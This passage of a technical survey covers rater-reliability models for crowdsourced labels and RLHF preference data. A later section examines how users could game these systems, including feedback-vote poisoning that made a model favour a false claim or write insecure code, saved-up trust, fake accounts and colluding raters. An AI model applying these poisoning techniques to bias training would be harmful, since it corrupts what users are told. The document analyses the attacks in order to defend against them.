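GLAD also did better than majority voting on real data, in a test where 20 online workers judged whether people in 160 photographs were smiling with enjoyment or just being sociable. Its labels matched those of certified experts on 125 photographs, against 115 for the majority vote. This is a modest result, since labeling every smile sociable would have matched the experts on 102.

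Because β is positive, GLAD assumes that a rater who beats chance on one item beats chance on all of them. It can represent a question on which competent raters have to guess, but not one that most of them get wrong in the same way, for example because of a common misconception about a drug. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how well an item separates good raters from bad ones and how easy it is to guess. All of these models infer an item's difficulty from the votes, without using its content.

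### Reading the item itself

Suppose three users with the same track records reject an assistant's statement that adults may take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, and also reject its statement that they may take up to 40. Dawid–Skene gives both objections the same probability of being right. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) writes the model's score for a label as the logarithm of the label's base rate plus one term for each rater, and none of these terms depends on the item's content. The model therefore judges a claim only by who made it and how common such claims are. It has an equivalent of the letter that intelligence analysts use to grade a source, but not of the number they use to grade the content separately.

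Raykar and colleagues fill this gap with a classifier, a program that reads the item's features and estimates the probability of each label. For a yes-or-no question, the result is a sum:

$$\log \frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \log \frac{p(x_i)}{1-p(x_i)} + \sum_j \log \frac{P(y_{ij} \mid \text{yes})}{P(y_{ij} \mid \text{no})}$$

Here q_i is the final probability of "yes" and p(x_i) is the classifier's estimate from the item's features, which replaces the base rate. In the worked case, the pharmacist's yes contributes 2.20 and each user's no contributes −0.41, for a total of 1.39, or a probability of 80%. If the classifier had given the answer only a 5% probability of being correct, its term would be −2.94 and the final probability would be 17%.

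The test used simulated radiologists and 2,115 regions of breast X-rays for which biopsies had established whether there was cancer. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless region. Estimating the labels from the votes alone gave 92.1%, and estimating them together with the classifier gave 97.2%. The simulation favours the method because the simulated radiologists followed the model's assumptions exactly. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, the full method scored 94.4% and majority voting 93.7%, a difference too small to mean much in so few cases.

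The classifier supplies something like a separate credibility grade, but the grade isn't independent of the raters, because the classifier learns from labels that the model infers from their ratings. If most raters share a mistaken belief about a drug, the classifier will learn it and then appear to confirm it. Checking the claim against a drug reference would avoid this, because the reference doesn't depend on the raters.

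*BayesPath* (2026), a system that reads images of tissue, shows how such a check could be built into a statistical model. It replaces the shared base rate with a separate starting probability for each slide, based on an initial scan. The same AI observer then labels many views of the slide, and the system scales down the votes so that together they count as one. The system detected, without any true labels, that the observer tended to mistake heart tissue for muscle. A developer could similarly set each complaint's starting probability by consulting a reference before counting any votes.

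Truth discovery, a neighbouring field, deals with websites that contradict one another. TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) rates a website by the average confidence in the facts it provides, and rates a fact by the websites that provide it. In its basic form, confidence in a fact is the probability that the sites providing it are not all wrong, so two sites with 60% trustworthiness give 84%. Similar facts also raise confidence in each other. The method works for questions with any number of possible answers, such as who wrote a book, where a full confusion matrix would be impractical.

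Pasternack and Roth, in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, object that algorithms of this type ignore what the user already knows. Their method adds this knowledge as logical rules, which can express both common sense and specific facts. For example, a rule that a safe dose must be smaller than a lethal one could exclude any claim that violates it, however many sites repeated the claim.

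### Comparison with the Admiralty Code

| | Admiralty Code | Dawid–Skene | Model with a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the source's grade | Past record, as officers judge it | Match with labels inferred from all the raters | Match with labels inferred from raters and content |
| Basis of the claim's grade | Confirmation and fit with existing knowledge | The raters' votes and a base rate | The raters' votes and the item's features |
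| How the two are estimated | Separately | Jointly | Jointly |
| Newcomers | Graded F | Start as average raters, if the developer adds imaginary votes | The same |
| Reports needed | One, plus a history for grades A to E | Several raters per item and many items per rater | Similar, plus enough items to train the classifier |
| Can a person inspect the reasoning? | Yes, if the officer recorded it | Each vote's weight, but its origin is spread over all the data | The same, though the classifier may be opaque |

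The NATO scheme and Dawid–Skene suit different conditions. In *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues observe that the NATO scheme seems to assume a fairly small set of sources whom officers can track, with few newcomers. They argue that if every report is rated F6, meaning that neither the source's reliability nor the report's truth can be judged, nothing follows from any of them. Dawid–Skene can start with no record for any rater, as long as the raters judge some of the same items and enough of them do better than chance.

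Ulicny and colleagues also note that a simple count of true statements gives a source as much credit for placing a man in a café as for predicting an invasion. Statistical models have the same problem. GLAD gives more credit for difficult items, but it would still assign a single ability score to a rater who is careful about trivia and careless about doses. Keeping a separate record for each subject would help, but each record would then contain fewer votes.

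Joint estimation is consistent with probability theory, since a report links the source's reliability to the claim's truth. But it can penalise a source for knowing more than everyone else. Suppose a regulator lowers a dose limit, and the pharmacist with 90% accuracy objects to ten outdated answers, while five users with 70% accuracy approve each one. If each answer is treated as equally likely to be right or wrong before seeing the votes, Dawid–Skene gives each objection about a 12% chance of being correct, so the next update counts roughly nine of her ten correct objections as mistakes. If the developer had first consulted the new guidance and set the probability that each answer was wrong at 95%, the same votes would give each objection a 71% chance of being correct, and most of them would count in her favour.

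## Does modelling rater reliability improve training on human preferences?

Statistical models of raters can recover better labels, but developers also need to know whether those labels produce a better assistant. Recent studies suggest that modelling raters helps somewhat when their votes are careless or contradictory. There is much less evidence that developers can improve training by ranking ordinary users on trustworthiness.

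*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) weights annotators' votes by their estimated reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows a rater's weight to be negative. Raj corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, and Cai and Li try to find careless users. Only two of these studies had real raters, and each had its own standard for the right answer.

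| Study | Raters | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Real annotators | No known answer. An automatic judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated experts | The programmed reward in robot-control tasks |
| Raj | Real people | Each person's own scores for answers held back from the fitting |
| Cai and Li | Simulated users | The scores of an existing reward model |

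### Giving contested pairs less weight

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, starts with a Dawid–Skene model in which a rater can label answer A better, answer B better, or the two tied. RGPO then drops every pair whose most probable label is a tie. A rater's reliability q is their average accuracy across the three labels, so someone who guesses gets about 1/3.

The method then decides how strongly each remaining pair should influence training. Let p be the share of votes for A, leaving out tie votes and counting each other vote in proportion to q. The pair's weight is

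$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1 - H(p)}{\lambda} + 1\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where H is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. The training loss for the pair is multiplied by w. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs alike.

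This formula handles guessers poorly. If a rater with a reliability of 0.9 prefers A and a guesser prefers B, the weight falls from 0.88 to 0.58, whereas under Bayes' rule the guess would have no effect.

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and compared the results with training on unweighted votes. RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 were for SimPO, where the average gain was 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for DPO and IPO.

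SimPO had more to gain from RGPO because it worked badly on the HelpSteer2 data. It cut one model's win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 25.6%. RGPO mostly limited the damage from training on this dataset, since in 11 of the 18 HelpSteer2 results the model trained with RGPO did worse than the same model without any preference training.

The results for MultiPref are more encouraging. Used with DPO, RGPO raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Using the estimated labels without the weights gave 45.4%, and using the weights without the estimated labels gave 42.5%, so most of the gain came from the labels. The labels also raised the share of pairs counted as ties from 12% to 29%, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out contested pairs. Removing pairs on which annotators had reported low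 confidence gave 45.2%, although RGPO had a clearer advantage on the study's other test.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were one person. They found systematic differences between the positions, but these could reflect how the dataset was put together rather than differences between people. The gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence that RGPO found the more reliable annotators.

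### Reversing a rater's votes

Hosseini and colleagues add one number per rater, α, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose A is better than B by two points. A rater with α = 1 picks A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 picks it half the time, and one with α = −1 picks it 12% of the time. Training estimates the scores and the α values together. As in GLAD, if a rater's α is negative, the model treats their vote for one option as evidence for the other.

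The raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because they all contribute to one reward model. This would suit assistants, whose users rarely see the same answers. However, the paper's proof assumes that raters have some pairs in common. Under that assumption, the votes determine the scores, except that all of the scores could be reversed. Without common pairs, the method depends on how well the reward model generalises from one rater's pairs to another's.

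As with Dawid–Skene, the votes alone aren't enough to rule out a complete reversal. The researchers therefore start training with every score at zero and every rater's weight equal, so that the first updates follow the majority. In simulations with ten experts, this recovered the true ranking about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, but never when there were one reliable expert and three adversarial ones.

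In a task where a simulated robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of four experts reversed every judgement. Training on the true reward gave a 100% success rate. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the best alternative. The alternatives were designed for scattered errors, so a rater who is always wrong was an unusually hard test for them. When that expert guessed instead, the gap narrowed.

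An expert who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two guessers and a fifth expert, the average return after 500 comparisons was 533 if the fifth reversed every judgement and 263 if the fifth guessed. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. But an expert who reversed only some judgements, as ordinary users are probably more likely to do, ended up with a weight near zero or slightly above it. Reversing votes is therefore likely to help less when training assistants.

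### Finding careless users

Cai and Li propose a way to estimate how carefully people choose between two answers to their own questions. The developer takes the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be better overall. If μ is the share of comparisons that the better model should win, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

$$P(\text{user picks the better model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

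Suppose μ is 74%. A fully attentive user should then pick the better model about 37 times in 50, while someone clicking at random should pick it about 25 times. Chance typically moves these counts by three or four, so 50 comparisons are enough to tell most attentive users from random clickers. Nobody has to repeat a question or judge an answer that another user has seen.

The researchers simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each. They kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. The table gives its win rate against the same model before this training.

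| μ | All users | Estimated most attentive users | Users chosen by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, careful and careless users both pick each one half the time, so the method can't tell which users are careful. The other results favour the method because the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes. Real users may also be lazy in systematic ways, such as by always choosing the longer answer.

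The method also needs a small amount of outside information, because different combinations of μ and attentiveness can produce the same results. Users pick the better model 60% of the time if μ is 60% and everyone is fully attentive, but also if μ is 100% and everyone's attentiveness is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, which takes far less work than checking each user.

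A user can look careless for other reasons. Someone who mostly asks about a subject on which the two models are equally good will choose each about half the time. If the developer estimates μ from what most users like, and one model is popular because it flatters them, users who dislike flattery will look careless too.

### Correcting for generous and harsh raters

Raj's method, PEBS, deals with people whose judgement may be perfectly good but who use the scale differently. One person might give a decent answer 50 out of 100, and another 80. PEBS models a person's score as

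$$\text{score} = \alpha_j \times \text{reward} + \beta_j$$

where β_j is how generous person j is and α_j how strongly their scores respond to quality. Estimates from a few ratings are noisy, so PEBS moves each one towards the average for all raters. The person's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² measures how much people really differ and V how uncertain the estimate is. If these are equal, and someone's ratings look 20 points more generous than average, PEBS adjusts for 10.

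On PRISM, with 1,394 people, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's held-out scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Fitting each person separately, without moving the estimates towards the average, reduced it by 7.0%. PEBS needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than one correction for everybody.

Adjusting only for generosity reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the benefit came from β. But β cancels out when a person compares two answers, and a positive α never changes which one scores higher. The individual corrections therefore left accuracy at predicting people's choices unchanged at 68.3%. PEBS could still help where training uses the size of the scores.

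Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the result. Accuracy on unseen users' choices rose by 12.9 points for one model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 for another in a single run. Relabelling with the uncorrected scores would presumably pick the same winners, since the correction doesn't change the order of the scores. The improvement may therefore come from replacing people's votes with a reward model's scores rather than from correcting for individual raters.

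### People who know some subjects better than others

A single reliability score per person can be badly wrong for a particular subject. Suppose a pharmacist is right 95% of the time about medicines and 55% of the time about code, and votes equally often on both, so she is right 75% of the time overall. Under Bayes' rule, a vote from someone with 75% accuracy shifts the log odds by 1.10. Her votes on medicines should shift them by 2.94 and her votes on code by 0.20, so the single score gives her medicine votes about a third of their proper weight and her code votes about five times theirs.

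The developer could replace α_k in Hosseini and colleagues' formula with a separate number for each subject. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, changes the Bradley–Terry formula in a related way to account for how well an annotator can be expected to judge. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

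Learning these numbers from votes is harder. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let teachers' expertise vary with the situation but specified it in advance for simulated teachers. Czempin and colleagues (2025) estimated expertise, but they mostly assumed that nobody was adversarial and used a trusted set of answers to choose the final model.

Scoring each subject separately also leaves fewer votes for estimating each score. If someone's accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 50 checked votes is typically off by about 6 percentage points. Dividing those votes evenly among ten subjects raises the typical error to about 19 points for each. A sensible compromise would start each subject's score at the person's overall record and adjust it as votes on that subject accumulate, much as PEBS does with rating scales.

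How reliably people rate may depend more on the subject than on the person. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistently 97 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on different themes, such as privacy and self-harm. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between people, and age, education and politics had almost no predictive value. Individual expertise could still matter, since it would appear in the unexplained variance, but the result suggests that developers should look for kinds of questions that nearly everyone answers unreliably.

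### The same person on a different day

A person's reliability can also change while the topic stays the same. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and rated a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

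Fatigue could explain some of this. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn that long or complex tasks increase errors from fatigue and recommend dividing the work into short pieces. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the inconsistency more to unsettled opinions than to carelessness, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Many raters' preferences can also shift in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose such strain affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise be evenly divided, that answer gets 53% of the votes, and collecting more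 votes under the same conditions does not remove the bias.

A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher than the other. Training then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by exp(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 3.3.

If shared working conditions affected most raters' judgements in the same way, a reliability score based on agreement would penalise the raters who were unaffected. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

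All these figures are illustrative, and the paper proposes an audit but doesn't measure an effect. Its evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. A developer with timestamps and rater IDs could test the idea by checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, while allowing for changes in the questions and instructions; stable preferences would count against it.

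Repeating questions is a cheaper way to find unstable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But repeats won't reveal a change that lasts throughout the test. Cai and Li also point out that a platform cannot require ordinary users to answer twice.

### When the minority isn't wrong

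Suppose 100 people compare short answers with detailed ones. Seventy always choose the short answer and 30 always choose the detailed one. All of them know what they want, but a Dawid–Skene model would estimate that 70 are almost always right and 30 almost always wrong. RGPO would then treat the 70–30 split as nearly unanimous. Hosseini and colleagues' method would give the 30 people who prefer detail negative weights and count their votes as evidence that people want short answers.

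Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative weights are appropriate only when raters share an underlying goal, because otherwise reversing a dissenter's votes could override a valid preference. PEBS carries a milder version of this risk because it moves its estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average. This could affect under-represented groups most if they have provided fewer ratings. The method's predictions became worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends a separate check on minorities when unusual views matter to a decision.

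The same concern applies to Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They divided the raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, and counted an average verdict as "harmful" if most of the five gave at least about 50 out of 100. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

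The reversals also don't show which verdicts were right. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so using either half alone should change some close verdicts. If the less consistent raters were just more tolerant, removing them would make the assistant stricter without making the data more accurate.

The measure of inconsistency makes this a serious possibility. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of their ratings. Someone who rates every privacy question between 95 and 100 will tend to look consistent, while someone who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones may not. Ratings near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

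Ghafouri and colleagues would keep stable differences of opinion and exclude only answers with no real preference behind them. They acknowledge that a model with extra terms for raters and questions could fit the inconsistencies, but object that it would treat a person with no opinion like one whose opinion depends on the wording. In their view, the first person's answer should be discarded, while the second person needs a better question. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

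Researchers who model disagreement start instead with the kind of question raters are asked. Kraus and Kroll argue that when people count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. Judging whether a text is sexist or political, they say, requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, so developers should preserve the spread of answers. Some of that disagreement will still be error, which Kraus and Kroll would reduce with clear instructions, practice rounds and small pilot studies.

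Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing people to agree. They recount how researchers at UCLA wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television and got high agreement. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Developers can train models on the spread of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues developed to keep dissenting views instead of reducing them to a majority label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite Davani and colleagues' finding that models that preserve each annotator's perspective can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Such a model could predict that 30% of people want a detailed answer, and an assistant could then ask the user what they want or offer a choice.

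A developer could ask the 30 people again later, with different wording, before treating them as a minority with its own taste. If they keep choosing detailed answers, they probably do prefer them. But someone who always misremembers the paracetamol limit would also answer consistently, so this test can't settle questions of fact.

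## How can users game a reliability score, alone or together?

The raters discussed so far were careless or mistaken, or had different tastes. Some users may instead want an assistant to repeat something false, for example to promote a product or damage a company. If they know how the developer grades sources, they can behave in ways that earn a good grade.

### One user with many votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT (2025) tested how far a single user could change a model using only the chat window and the vote buttons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, and a tenth of the ratings rewarded a false claim about a fictional animal. Before training, the model picked the false claim over a true alternative 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short general-knowledge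 test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

Open-ended answers changed far less. The false claim appeared in only 16% of them even when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 examples. Code was an exception, since 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model write a known security flaw into 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen what a model already does more easily than it can replace what the model has learned. The attack was also much weaker when the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO, reaching about 11% on forced choices and 5% on open questions.

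The number of bad examples mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. This is probably because the bad votes all favor the same answer, while ordinary votes are about other subjects and don't offset them. Having many honest users therefore protects an answer only if some of them vote on it. The models tested were small and lacked the filters a company might use, so the percentages may not apply to commercial assistants.

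A source grade would stop the crudest version of this attack. If the developer knows which account cast each vote, 200 votes from one account for the same odd claim stand out, and a limit of five votes per account on any one subject would remove 195 of them. The grade would not stop someone who had first earned a good record, or who divided the votes among 40 accounts. It can't work if the developer detaches votes from accounts before looking for patterns. Checking the content could stop the attack in all these cases if the checker knows the animal doesn't exist or can recognise the flaw in the code.

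### Saved-up trust

A user can build a good record with honest reports and then use it to make a false one believable. Suppose a developer starts each account with one imaginary correct report and one imaginary wrong one. A user sends in 95 correct reports of obvious mistakes, such as misspelt drug names, and now has 96 correct out of 97, an estimated reliability of 99%. The user then falsely reports that a correct dose is wrong. If the developer gives this claim a prior probability of 5%, the report raises the odds that it is true from 1:19 to 96:19, or a probability of about 83%.

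Getting caught does this user little harm. After one exposed lie, the likelihood ratio falls from 96 to 48, so a second false claim with the same prior would still be rated 72% likely to be true. The first five false claims would all be rated more likely true than false, even if the developer exposed each one before the next arrived.

The 95 easy reports shouldn't count as evidence about doses. Almost anyone can spot a misspelling, so a liar could have sent them almost as easily as a pharmacist. If the developer kept a separate record for doses, the account would start at 50% on that subject and the false claim would stay at 5%. A user could still build up trust by first sending in 95 accurate dose corrections. The developer would at least gain those corrections, but one false dose might do more harm than they do good.

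For dangerous subjects, the developer can limit how much any record counts. If no source's reliability may exceed 90%, the false claim reaches a probability of only 32%. A surprising correction from an honest pharmacist with a perfect record would also stop at 32%. That seems acceptable if a 32% chance of a wrong dose is enough to send the answer to an expert.

### New names for old users

A user with a ruined record can open a new account. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) found that a good deal of cooperation can survive even when people can change identity easily, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a reputation. This arrangement unavoidably treats honest newcomers poorly too.

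This complicates the Admiralty Code's distinction between E, a source with a bad record, and F, a source with none. An intelligence officer can sensibly trust an F more than an E, because the harbour clerk can't come back as someone else. On a website, an E can become an F in minutes by opening a new account. Suppose 1,000 honest newcomers are right 70% of the time, and 500 returning liars who are always wrong join them. The average newcomer is now right only 47% of the time, so a developer who can't tell the two groups apart has no reason to count any newcomer's vote.

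Someone can also run many new accounts. If a developer assumes that newcomers are right 70% of the time and independent of one another, each report has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. Five matching reports have a combined ratio of 69, which raises the probability of a claim from 5% to 78%. Five accounts with no history can therefore have nearly as much influence as one account with 95 correct reports.

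### Scores that reward the wrong answer

Even a rater who doesn't want to deceive anyone may learn to answer dishonestly if the score rewards it. Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that this happens with models of the Dawid–Skene type, which estimate reliability from the raters' own votes. Suppose the model starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, and four of them approve an answer that the fifth, a pharmacist, knows to be wrong. If she also approves it, the model puts the chance that the answer is correct at 98.6% and credits her with 0.986 of a correct vote. If she objects, the model puts that chance at 92.7% and credits her with only 0.073, so she does better to agree with the others if she wants her votes to count in future.

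Scoring raters against the truth doesn't guarantee honesty either. In an example from Hao and Duan, a worker thinks there is a 60% chance that a road is congested. The platform later learns whether it was congested, and gives full weight to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to those within 0.5, and none to the rest. An honest report of 60% earns an average weight of 0.3, while a report of 80% earns 0.6.

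Their solution is to penalise the squared error. After each round, the platform multiplies a worker's weight by

$$1 - \alpha\,(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where α sets how quickly weights fall. The worker's expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest 60%, 0.28 for 80% and 0.40 for 100%, so honesty now costs the least. The method needs outcomes that the platform can verify later, such as readings from traffic sensors in the road.

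Under this rule, old reputations also wear off. For a platform with 100 workers that plans for 1,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.064. A newcomer who starts with a hundredth of an established worker's weight, and whose average squared error is 0.1 lower, overtakes that worker within 720 rounds, or within 360 if the newcomer starts with a tenth of the weight. But an established worker with 100 times a newcomer's weight who switched to giving only wrong answers would still outweigh a perfect newcomer for about 70 rounds, which is plenty of time to exploit the trust they had built up.

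Hao and Duan assume that raters want influence or payment, but someone who wants the assistant to repeat one particular falsehood may not mind losing a good reliability score once the falsehood is in the training data.

### One strategic voter

A person can also manipulate training by exaggerating a genuine preference. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing ways of learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

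In one of their examples, with brevity and caution standing in for the abstract features, style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caution. One user cares only about brevity and another only about caution. If both vote honestly, A is worth 0.5 to each, a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 to the first user and nothing to the second, so training picks A. If the first user instead votes as though caution were bad, A appears to be worth nothing to that user, its total falls to 0.5, and training picks B. The first user then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5.

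A user can exaggerate a preference by voting for it every time, because votes don't record strength of feeling and the Bradley–Terry formula infers it from consistency. A user who picks cautious answers 70% of the time appears to value them 0.85 points above the alternatives, while one who picks them 99% of the time appears to value them 4.6 points above.

In the worst case, one strategic labeller can eliminate almost all the benefit the group would have got from the best possible assistant. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for one method, which adds up everyone's estimated preferences. In their example, the labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about. The proof does not show how often this happens.

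Preventing this completely can sacrifice most of the average benefit to labellers. With k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, so with 100 labellers it may achieve only 1%. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may be useless to everybody.

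Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst of this loss by taking the median of people's estimated preferences on each feature instead of the average. Suppose five people want caution levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the person who wants 6 claims to want 100, the average jumps from 4 to 22.8, but the median stays at 4. With enough people and enough votes from each, this method comes close to the best outcome, and people gain almost nothing by lying. But it requires the assistant to adjust every feature independently, which is often impossible in real answers because adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

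Another solution is to ignore strength of feeling. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a separate majority vote on each choice between two answers is strategyproof, because exaggerating a preference doesn't change the result. Following one randomly chosen person is strategyproof too. They assume that the developer already has each person's reported preferences and doesn't need to estimate them from noisy votes. But a majority vote lets 51 people with a slight preference override 49 who would suffer serious harm.

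None of these methods ensures that the assistant learns what is true. A strategyproof method gives people a reason to report what they really want, so someone who wants the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose can sincerely vote for it. The guarantee also assumes that each person has only one identity.

### Three raters who copy one another

Suppose five raters judge many answers as correct or incorrect, and half of the answers are correct. Two raters are honest, work independently and are right 80% of the time. The other three agree in advance to give the same verdict, which they choose by tossing a coin.

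Because the colluders are always the majority, a Dawid–Skene model that starts from the majority vote treats their coin toss as the truth. It rates the colluders 100% accurate and the honest raters, who match the coin half the time, 50% accurate. In the next round, the colluders' perfect ratings let their votes decide every label, so nothing changes and the calculation stops. Only half the labels are right, yet the model assigns each one a probability of 100%. The two honest raters alone, with ties broken at random, would have produced labels that were 80% right.

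Starting the calculation from a different point doesn't help the honest raters, because raters who never disagree with each other look the same as raters who never make mistakes. Under the model, the colluders' version fits the votes better than the truth does until at least eleven honest raters take part.

The problem is that the bad raters coordinate, not that there are many of them. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the crowd are spammers and majority voting fails, but Dawid–Skene quickly finds the right labels. This works because spammers who guess separately agree with one another only by chance. The five raters in the example average 62% accuracy, well above chance, so a developer who checked only the average would see nothing wrong. Testing even one colluder on questions whose answers the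 developer already knows would reveal the coin tossing.

### Limiting each source's influence

A simple defence is to limit the weight of any one rater. If the developer caps every estimated accuracy at 80%, each colluder counts as a good rater instead of a perfect one, but three colluders still outvote two honest raters.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, describes the general problem that many fake identities can together outweigh a trusted reviewer. The design gives every new identity a minimum weight w, so m fake identities add influence in proportion to m times w. If an established reviewer counts a hundred times as much as a newcomer, 101 fake newcomers outweigh the reviewer. Newcomers must wait before they can gain influence, but the paper calls this a weak barrier against a patient adversary and recommends additional measures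 such as rate limits.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a much stronger guarantee for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another or to try things such as films and restaurants. Honest users who follow its protocol do nearly as well as if they had known from the start whom to avoid, even if dishonest users are in the majority and coordinate perfectly. The protocol gradually adjusts how often each pair should deal with each other, based on whether past dealings went well for the users.

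Each dishonest user still does some damage before the others can identify them. Over k interactions per user, that damage grows at most in proportion to k^(2/3), so the damage per interaction shrinks as k increases. Christiano proves that no protocol can get the total below the order of k^(1/2). For 1,000 interactions, the two bounds are about 100 and 32, ignoring constant factors.

Christiano's guarantee relies on verifiable identities, because otherwise an attacker could keep adding users who each do a little damage. His approach also lets groups with different tastes receive different recommendations. Users of a shared assistant can't be separated this way, because the same training affects everyone's answers. The approach therefore suits personal recommendations better than votes that train a common model.

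### Paying raters to be honest

Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their report predicts another rater's. It is meant to make honesty profitable when nobody can check the answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005, according to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014).

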